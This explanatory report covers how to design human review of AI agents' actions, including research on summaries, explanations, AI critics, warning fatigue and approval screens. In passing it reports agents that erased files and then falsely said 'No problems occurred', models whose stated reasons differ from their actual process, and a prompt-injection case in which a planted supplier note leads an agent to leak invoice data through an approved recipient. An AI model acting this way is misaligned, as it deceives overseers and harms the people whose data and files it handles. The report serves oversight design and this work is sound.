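For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct:

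| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 20 of 35 | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 22 of 35 | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 27 of 35 | 8 min 45 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price at one of them, and a flowchart shows the steps much more clearly than the mistake. A list of requirements instead makes the reviewer ask whether the answer meets each one.

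The list's lead is uncertain because each summary came with different tasks, and some errors may have been easier to spot. Participants with the list also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra checking.

In the third study, the researchers combined the list with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

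| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants here caught errors 41 seconds faster, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Hedges' g, the measure used earlier for human-AI teams, is 41 divided by 62, or 0.66, reduced slightly by a correction for small samples. Researchers commonly call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

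The confidence intervals matter more than these labels. The interval for speed runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown. Only the interval for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The researchers also compared several subsets of the answers, which makes it more likely that one result would stand out by chance.

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

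Twelve people are enough to reveal common problems. If a design confuses a quarter of its users, a study of 12 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Measuring a small benefit takes far more people. By a common rule of thumb, a study that compares two separate groups needs about 16 / g² people in each, or nearly 500 for an effect of g = 0.18. A study in which everyone tries both versions needs fewer people, but usually more than 12.

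The rise in misplaced confidence still deserves attention because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, the way ticks were assigned may have contributed to it. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent's own trace recorded it as met, even if that was wrong. A safer design would show a tick only after a person or separate software had checked the requirement against a source.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored and what it had failed to find. A trace of completed steps leaves this out, although a missing price caused many of the errors in the aquarium task.

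### When explanations help and when they mislead

Many systems also explain why they reached an answer. An explanation can reduce overreliance on wrong answers if checking it is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the system's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

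Seeing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve themselves fairly easily. A written route ("left, up, right") did not help, because following it took too much effort. When the software turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. In one experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. This suggests an approval screen should state what is at stake, such as the $40,000 due on Friday.

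A wrong route through a maze visibly breaks a rule, but a wrong argument in fluent prose may not. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave difficult science and mathematics problems to people who mostly could not solve them. Each person judged eight AI answers, of which four were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

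| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about four percentage points. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Arguments for and against did best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. The result agrees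 with the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, in which arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong.

Evidence that a reviewer can check seems more useful than either kind of argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was more accurate than the raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore studied how different kinds of AI help affected people's judgements of these sentences.

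Showing raters search results and quoted passages raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% with it, 61.5% without). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was sure about and people with evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

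In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is next to them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognise when an explanation was persuasive but misleading. Palod and colleagues' participants had no such evidence and could not easily judge the arguments themselves.

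In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters relied too much on a verdict that came with a confidence score, even though the scores were fairly accurate. When a screen expresses uncertainty, a statement such as "Nobody has confirmed the change by phone" is more useful than a figure such as "65% confident" because it shows the reviewer what to check next.

### Why a model's stated reasons may be wrong

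When a language model explains an action, it generates more text rather than reading out the calculations that led to the action. Suppose an agent chooses a supplier because its name came first in a list, then writes that it chose the supplier with the lowest price. If that price really is the lowest, a reviewer who checks it will find nothing wrong. But if someone later sorts the list differently, the agent may choose an expensive supplier and give an equally convincing reason.

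Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can influence the answer, so it may reveal more than a justification written afterwards, but it can still omit something that affected the answer. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always follow their written reasoning, and that correct reasoning and correct answers are only loosely connected. Major AI companies also tend to show users a summary instead of the original reasoning, and the summary may introduce errors.

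Readers can't easily tell which explanations reflect how a model reached its answer. In the same study, one model solved the problems and a different model wrote arguments for the first model's answers. In 83% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% when they saw the reasoning the first model had written while solving the problem.

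Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined incidents and demonstrated attacks in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A reviewer should therefore see the state of the files as well as the agent's report.

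An unfaithful explanation of a single decision may do little harm if the reviewer can check the result. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that in such cases, whether the reviewer can verify an explanation matters more than whether it reflects the model's actual process. If the account number matches the signed contract and the supplier confirms the invoice, the payment is correct whatever led the agent to propose it. Faithfulness matters more when a company decides whether to let the agent make the next thousand payments unsupervised, because that decision depends on how the agent will behave in new cases.

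Interpretability tools are meant to show what influenced a model without relying on the model's own explanation. Some examine its internal calculations, while others estimate which parts of the input most affected the output. They could expose a false reason, such as the claim about the lowest price. But Jain and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that showing people the influential features of an input has not reliably helped them judge when to trust an AI system, and has sometimes increased overreliance. Even a faithful explanation can take too long to check or show only part of what happened. To help a finance reviewer, a tool would have to identify something the reviewer can act on, such as the sentence in an email that led the agent to change an account number.

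### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can also look for faults in another system's work and show them to the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer false ones.

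Newer systems can find many errors, but each misses different ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A critic may likewise fail to notice that an agent never looked up a price. A list of requirements can help because the reviewer can see which requirements have no evidence beside them.

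Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined list may have contained many. Long lists of criticism are a practical problem even when most points are valid. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but the AI reviews were longer than readers wanted and did not reliably separate serious problems from minor ones. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study in which software teams resolved 73.8% of automated comments on their code but took longer to finish each review.

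Following an AI critic's advice can also create work later. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the AI suggestions developers adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than human suggestions. The AI suggestions may still have been good, since a necessary safety check also adds code, but a reviewer should not treat every comment as something to fix.

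Critics seem most useful for checking material that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code behind a paper and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI did better only at checking the code. A critic for the supplier payment could read every attachment and past invoice. It should then show the reviewer the few most serious problems, each with a link to the relevant passage.

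### Detail for ten seconds and for thirty minutes

An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, or about 40 words in ten seconds. Checking whether a claim is true takes much longer. Jain and colleagues' raters needed about four minutes to check one sentence, and participants in the final Microsoft study took nearly four minutes per answer. A reviewer with ten seconds can only compare facts that the software has already put side by side.

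For a small refund, the screen might read: "Refund $42 to M. Ortiz for order 8817, which cost $42. The customer reported a broken lamp and attached a photo. No earlier refunds. You can cancel until 6 p.m." If the refund were larger than the price of the order, the screen should show that first, with a button that holds the refund for a longer review. The screen should leave out the agent's reasoning, because the reviewer has no time to check it and could only be persuaded by it.

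A reviewer with thirty minutes to check a large payment could read about 7,000 words, but should spend most of that time checking sources. The screen can open with the requirements: the company ordered the goods, the goods arrived, the amount matches the invoice, and the account matches the contract. Each requirement should link to the original document. The agent's assumptions and anything it could not find should come next. The full trace should be searchable, because a summary may leave out the step where an error occurred. The screen can show the agent's arguments and any AI critique after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

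## Choosing between one interface and several

The same reviewer may have ten seconds to decide on a refund and thirty minutes for a supplier payment. A company can build a separate program for each kind of decision, but one program can serve both as long as high-stakes decisions look and work differently from routine ones.

Two decisions can share a record, a queue or a form. The record is the history of what people asked for, what the agent did and what reviewers decided. The queue is the list of cases waiting for a person to review them. The form is how a request looks and what the reviewer has to do to approve or stop it. Sharing the record has clear advantages and sharing the queue usually helps, but using one form for everything can teach people to approve requests without checking them.

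Commercial agents often give users little choice of oversight interface. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from two companies and found that they tended either to ask the user for decisions very often or to let an automated checker decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some agents ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Such a request looks much the same whether the action is trivial or dangerous.

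### One record for every decision

An action can look harmless but complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

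The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
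| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, including the instructions and the history. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the links than without them, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each interface.

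Decisions with the history took at least twice as long as those with the short description. The extra time is reasonable for a change to a supplier's bank details, but nobody could spend it on each of 1,900 internal edits a day. The software can keep one record of everything and show only a small part of it for routine decisions.

At the invented company, a shared record lets the page for a supplier payment show that the agent changed the account number three days earlier because of an email nobody confirmed. A payment program with a separate history would leave that out.

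A shared record also makes handovers easier. When someone checking customer messages finds a suspicious one and passes it to finance, the finance reviewer can open the same history instead of relying on a colleague's summary. If the reviewer goes home halfway through a case, the next person can see which documents the first one checked.

Using one program can also reduce mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about which setting a machine is in. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which was done with the same knob. Someone who supervises agents in three programs could similarly forget which agents wait for approval and which act after a delay. A single screen can show the rule beside each request. But the same key should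 not stop a message in one list and approve a payment in another, because that would create the same problem as the knob.

A shared record can still limit who sees and approves what. A company that divides payment duties to prevent fraud should keep that division inside a shared program. Separate programs still make sense when the work has little in common. A physician who approves acne prescriptions gains nothing from seeing a software team's file edits, and the software team should not see patient records.

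### How routine notices weaken a rare warning

The main argument against a shared form is that habituation can spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who get used to harmless notices also pay less attention to a security warning they have not yet seen in the task. The researchers recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice reported the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to go on.

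Each person also saw one of five other messages, which ended the task. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notices. The rest saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14 notices. Four of the messages imitated real ones from the Firefox browser, and two of these looked much like the notices. The fifth was a picture of a yellow duck.

The published odds imply these rates for the four browser messages:

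| Message | Looked like the notices? | Clicked through before any notices | Clicked through after 14 notices | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes, the most | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Install a browser add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |

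An odds ratio of 2.60 means that the ratio of people who clicked through to people who did not was 2.6 times as high after the notices. The result for the location request is fairly clear. The add-on result was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. The intervals for the other two messages are so wide that a sizeable effect remains possible. The four messages also differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked.

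The researchers included the duck to test for fatigue. People who were tired or rushing by the fifteenth picture should have dismissed any message faster, however strange it looked. But in the researchers' model, they responded to the duck only about 0.2 seconds faster than people who saw it at the start, and the difference was not significant. For the location request, the difference was about 1.1 seconds, so general fatigue cannot easily explain why people hurried through it. The duck gave them nothing risky to accept, though, so it is more direct evidence against fatigue as an explanation for their speed than for their choices.

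A distinctive look may not remove the effect completely. The paper treats the message about saving a program as unaffected, but its figures show that people responded about half a second faster after the notices (p = 0.021). Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have learned where to click.

A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. Habituation to ordinary notices again carried over to warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or used a different mode of interaction. The carry-over is unconscious, so it can affect people who know that a warning is not an ordinary notice. Training staff to tell the two apart may therefore help little.

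A different mode of interaction could be a slider instead of a button. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues proposed this in an earlier experimental plan, *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. They reasoned that people learn the whole sequence of movements for dismissing a notice, and that an unfamiliar movement interrupts it. If a developer presses the same key to approve a hundred file edits, the first request to delete a database should require something other than that key.

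### Warnings that change or require an answer

Even a distinctive warning can become familiar. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed phone apps from a special app store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data.

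Over three weeks, some students saw a warning that always looked the same, while others saw one whose colours, symbols or animation changed each time. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the group with the fixed warning rejected only 55%, while the group with the changing warning rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, so even a moderate number can weaken people's attention. Ignorance does not explain the decline, because the students had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject. Their attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. However, about a third of the warnings involved risky permissions, a much higher share than most reviewers of AI agents would see.

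Reviewers work faster when information stays in the same place, so changing the screen's appearance slows them down. A payment screen that moved the account number every day could also cause new mistakes. It is probably better to keep the facts in place and make the reviewer do something with the most important one.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of design by repeatedly showing people a pop-up message and then changing some of its text. With an ordinary message, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Designs that made people wait before dismissing the message helped, but several became less effective with repetition. The two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text worked as well after many repetitions as after few.

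For a supplier payment, the reviewer could type the last four digits of the account number from the signed contract. This is more useful than typing "yes" or waiting five seconds, because it makes the reviewer look up where the money should go.

### What hospital drug alerts show about severity levels

Hospitals have used interrupting alerts for decades, and doctors override most of them. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may be dangerous together, the ordering software shows an alert. Three hospitals made it increasingly hard to continue:

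- In Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors could choose a reason from a list but did not always do so. They overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020, according to Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.
- In Leuven, Belgium, doctors had to type a reason and enter their password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that they still overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts in the most severe category.
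- At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. They overrode 65% of 170 alerts, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, report.

The hospitals used different lists of dangerous combinations, so the figures do not measure the effect of each obstacle, and they do not prove that the doctors were careless. In Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them. About half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners. Doctors often triggered these alerts by replacing one drug with the other, because the software looked for any two prescriptions within a week of each other. The hospital needed software that could recognise a replacement, and a louder alert would have made the problem worse.

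Requiring doctors to give a reason also produced little information in Hokkaido, where they chose "other" nearly every time. They had at least spoken to a pharmacist, and the researchers found no record of harm from the combinations that the doctors went ahead with.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) seems to offer strong evidence for using different forms of alert. The study compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that presented alerts differently according to severity, and 34% at the hospital that did not.

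But the first hospital's software used a "hard stop" for the most severe combinations, which prevented doctors from ordering both drugs. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) explains that acceptance was also 100% in outpatient clinics because the system required the doctor to remove one of the drugs. The 100% therefore shows that a limit enforced by software works, but not whether a distinctive warning makes people more careful.

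The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of them at the hospital with severity levels and 10% at the other. But the hospitals may also have differed in their doctors, patients and software. At the first hospital, the least severe alerts also appeared without interrupting anyone. The presentation slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* suggests that doctors there were probably less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. The higher acceptance rate may have come from removing unimportant interruptions, making the important ones look different, or both.

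*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) examines a change in the opposite direction. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own outpatient system, which had hard stops and clearly different severity levels, with a commercial one. In the new system, every alert interrupted the doctor, none was a hard stop, and the severity levels differed only in colour, icon and label.

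Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of moderate ones from 29.3% to 7.5%. Some of the drop for severe alerts was inevitable once doctors could override them. The new system also interrupted doctors about six times as often and warned about more drug combinations, but acceptance fell even for the same drug pairs. For one common pair, an antidepressant and a stomach drug, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

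The hospital later hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that the number of alerts explains only part of the problem and that the loss of clear severity levels probably explains more. Their case is weaker than it looks because it relies partly on the 2009 comparison, which they describe as a change over time within one system, although it compared two hospitals.

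The new system had two other features that an agent's approval screen should avoid. Alerts appeared when the doctor signed the order, after most of the work was done, and the doctor could dismiss a whole batch with one click. A reviewer should never be able to approve a supplier payment in the same click as 20 refunds. If only a red label distinguishes the payment from the refunds, the reviewer may soon stop noticing the label.

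### One queue with few interruptions

Sharing a queue can shorten waiting times, but the software still has to select which cases interrupt the reviewer. In process plants such as refineries, an alarm is supposed to mean that an operator must act. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems, treats about one alarm in ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two in ten minutes as the most they can manage. It suggests giving only around 5% of alarms the highest priority.

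If every message, refund and payment at the invented company interrupted its reviewer, the reviewer would face 100 interruptions in an eight-hour day, or just over two every ten minutes. Adding the internal edits would raise that to more than 40 every ten minutes. The benchmark comes from a different kind of work, so the company should treat it as a rough guide, but it is still a good reason to let most cases wait in a list without interrupting the reviewer.

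Cockpit alerts offer a way to decide which cases should interrupt. US rules for large aircraft rank alerts by how soon the crew must notice and respond:

- A warning needs immediate awareness and an immediate response.
- A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response.
- An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response.

Warnings must be red and cautions amber or yellow. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The rules also restrict other uses of these colours so that a red light keeps its meaning.

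This ranking is by urgency, which designers can easily confuse with stakes. A large payment has high stakes but is rarely urgent, because the agent waits for an answer, so it needs a demanding decision process but no alarm. If the agent suddenly starts issuing ten refunds a minute, each refund has low stakes but the situation is urgent, and the software should stop the refunds and alert the reviewer at once.

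The company can therefore use one queue sorted by deadline, with a separate, rarely used signal for emergencies. Each case should still open in a format that suits its stakes.

### Interfaces that change with risk

Software could choose the interface for each request by estimating the request's risk. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype in which a monitoring agent assesses the task's complexity, its apparent risk and how comfortable the user seems. If the agent detects a beginner or sensitive data, it adds explanations and approval steps, then quietly removes them later.

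Early testers disagreed about how much oversight they wanted. One found the most cautious setting too annoying because it required approval for everything. Several did not notice the interface changing until the designers pointed it out. The article treats this as a sign that the changes felt seamless, but it is a problem for reviewers, who may still be counting on an approval step that has disappeared.

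A plain screen can also make a dangerous request look safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the script run any code it contains. If the software classifies the command by its name and shows the plain screen, the reviewer has even less reason to open the script.

The benefit therefore depends on how many dangerous actions the software recognises. Let q be the share it recognises and shows in a special form, c₁ the reviewer's catch rate with that form, and c₂ the catch rate with the plain form. The overall catch rate is

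q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₂

Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of dangerous actions when every request looks the same. If the software instead shows the actions it recognises as dangerous in a special form, the reviewer catches 80% of those, but only 10% of the dangerous actions shown in the plain form, because the plain form is reassuring. The overall rate rises to 73% if the software recognises 90% of dangerous actions, and falls to 24% if it recognises only 20%. The break-even point is about 29%, so with these invented numbers even fairly poor sorting would help. But an attacker who learns how to make an action look routine can push the software's recognition rate close to zero for that attack.

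Fixed rules are more predictable than letting software choose the interface. A change to bank details can always open the same demanding page, however the software rates the email that requested it. Software can still move an unusual request to a more demanding form, and it should give the reason. A person should decide whether to move a type of request to a simpler form, and reviewers should be told of the change. The interface should not become less demanding merely because a user seems confident, since confidence is a poor guide to whether people catch errors.

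Commercial agents do not seem to offer much of this yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes screening by risk as the only published approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, but finds it in none of the products it surveys. Screening by risk mainly determines when to interrupt the user, so a product would also need a suitable form for each interruption.

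### A design for the example company

The company with 2,000 actions a day could put all of them in one program with one record. The reviewer would see a single queue, but the cases would open in different forms:

| Action | How it appears | What the reviewer does | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal edits | A daily list of 95 random edits, plus any unusual ones | Marks each edit right or wrong | The edits stay |
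| Ordinary messages | A compact list with a 30-minute countdown | Reads them and stops any bad ones | The message goes out |
| Messages that make a promise or contain personal data | One at a time, with the customer's history | Approves or rewrites each one | The message waits |
| Small refunds | A list at the end of the day, with odd patterns first | Cancels any bad ones | The refunds go out that evening |
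| Changes to bank details | A full page | Phones the supplier and types the last four digits they give | The old account stays |
| Large payments | A full page | Records a first judgement, then types the last four digits from the contract | The payment waits |

The last column gives the strongest reason for using different forms. If ordinary messages and payments appeared in similar rows with similar buttons, a tired reviewer could easily forget which go ahead without an answer. The message list should therefore have only a "stop" button, and the payment page should have no default button and no keyboard shortcut for approval.

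Suppose the agent asks to move Hartwell Paper's payments to an account ending in 4471. When the reviewer selects the request, a full page opens that shows the phone number from the signed contract and hides the proposed account number. The reviewer calls the supplier, who says the account still ends in 9020. The reviewer types those digits, and the software rejects the change because they do not match the request.

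The page has to hide the number so that a hurried reviewer can't copy it from the request. The digits are also more useful than the typed reasons in Leuven because software can check them. If the supplier really had moved to the new account, the numbers would match and the reviewer could approve the change.

On Friday, the payment page shows Tuesday's rejected request near the top. The reviewer opens the contract and retypes the account's last four digits. If someone had changed the account in another way, the software would block the payment. While the payment page is open, the program holds outgoing messages so none goes out unread.

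If the extra steps take 30 seconds per action, two payments and three changes to bank details would add two and a half minutes to the day. Requiring the same steps for every internal edit would add almost 16 hours. The phone call takes longer, but the company would need it to check the change whichever interface it used.

The company also has to keep the full page rare. Managers may want it for every discount, complaint and unusual order, and each request may sound reasonable. The company could set a limit of ten full pages a day and require anyone who wants to add a new kind of case to justify it. Some cases should never reach the page. If the agent should never pay an account in a country where the company has no suppliers, the software should refuse the payment and offer no approval button, like a hospital's hard stop.

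Some parts of this design have better support than others. Hossain and colleagues tested the value of a history with requests from an AI agent, but their volunteers did not switch between quick and slow decisions. Yan varied which of an agent's actions needed approval but used the same action descriptions throughout, so the results cannot show whether different forms help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and adding a confirmation step if it is not, based on reports from software practitioners rather than a test of such a prompt.

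The distinctive page, the different gesture and the limit on interruptions have not been tested directly with AI agents, and the evidence for them comes from browser warnings, phone apps, hospitals, refineries and cockpits. Reviewers of agents may habituate more slowly, because they know their job is to find errors, or faster, because they see many more requests. Requiring the reviewer to type the account number depends least on how quickly they habituate, because the software will not release the payment until the digits match, even if the reviewer has stopped paying attention to the page.

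## Testing oversight and adjusting it

The payment page at the example company should stop a payment to the wrong account. The company can test this with a seeded error, a false request deliberately placed among the real ones in the queue. It can't measure the reviewers' catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many real errors they missed.

### Five measures of a review process

| Measure | How to get it | Main weakness |
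|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of seeded errors that reviewers stop | Real errors may be harder to notice |
| False rejections | Share of known harmless cases that reviewers stop | Somebody has to make sure the cases really are harmless |
| Time per case | Median time from opening a case to deciding it, for each type of action | A short time can mean skill or haste |
| Queue age | Age of the oldest waiting case, compared with its deadline | Reviewers can keep it low by approving everything |
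| Harm found later | Complaints, reversals and losses traced to approved actions | It arrives late and leaves out harm that nobody reports |

No single measure is enough to judge reviewers. If their catch rate rises from 70% to 90% after a stern email from management, but their false rejections rise from 2% to 15%, they have mostly become quicker to refuse.

Review times are most useful as a trend. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a timed drill in which staff practise stopping the system. A drill at Knight Capital might have revealed that the firm had no procedure for disconnecting its router.

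Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people change their behaviour once a measure becomes a target. For example, a reviewer whose manager penalises fast decisions can leave a case open while doing something else.

### What override rates can and cannot show

A careful reviewer and a careless one can approve the same share of requests, as the earlier calculation for coding agents showed. To tell them apart, the company needs to estimate how often the AI system is wrong. It can do this by having an expert with plenty of time judge a random sample of the system's actions without seeing the reviewers' decisions.

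If a share e of the actions is wrong and reviewers overturn a share o of all actions, then

catch rate ≤ o / e

Suppose the expert finds that 4% of actions are wrong, but reviewers overturn 1%. Even if every override was correct, they caught only a quarter of the errors. A high override rate is much weaker evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, because they may have overturned correct actions.

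In medicine, experts may disagree about which decisions were errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI system's recommendations to renew a prescription. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

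Counting every initial disagreement as an AI error would therefore give an error rate of 9% instead of 3%. But the 3% may be too low. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this procedure can clear a renewal that the first physician wrongly doubted but cannot find a bad one that the first approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician, who would not see the first one's answer.

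*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with each other. If two physicians agree on only nine cases in ten, a system cannot reliably agree with both of them more often than that. It helps to grade each disagreement by the harm it could have done. The company Doctronic did this, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, none of the graded cases exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are the company's own, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

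### What 24 catches out of 30 mean

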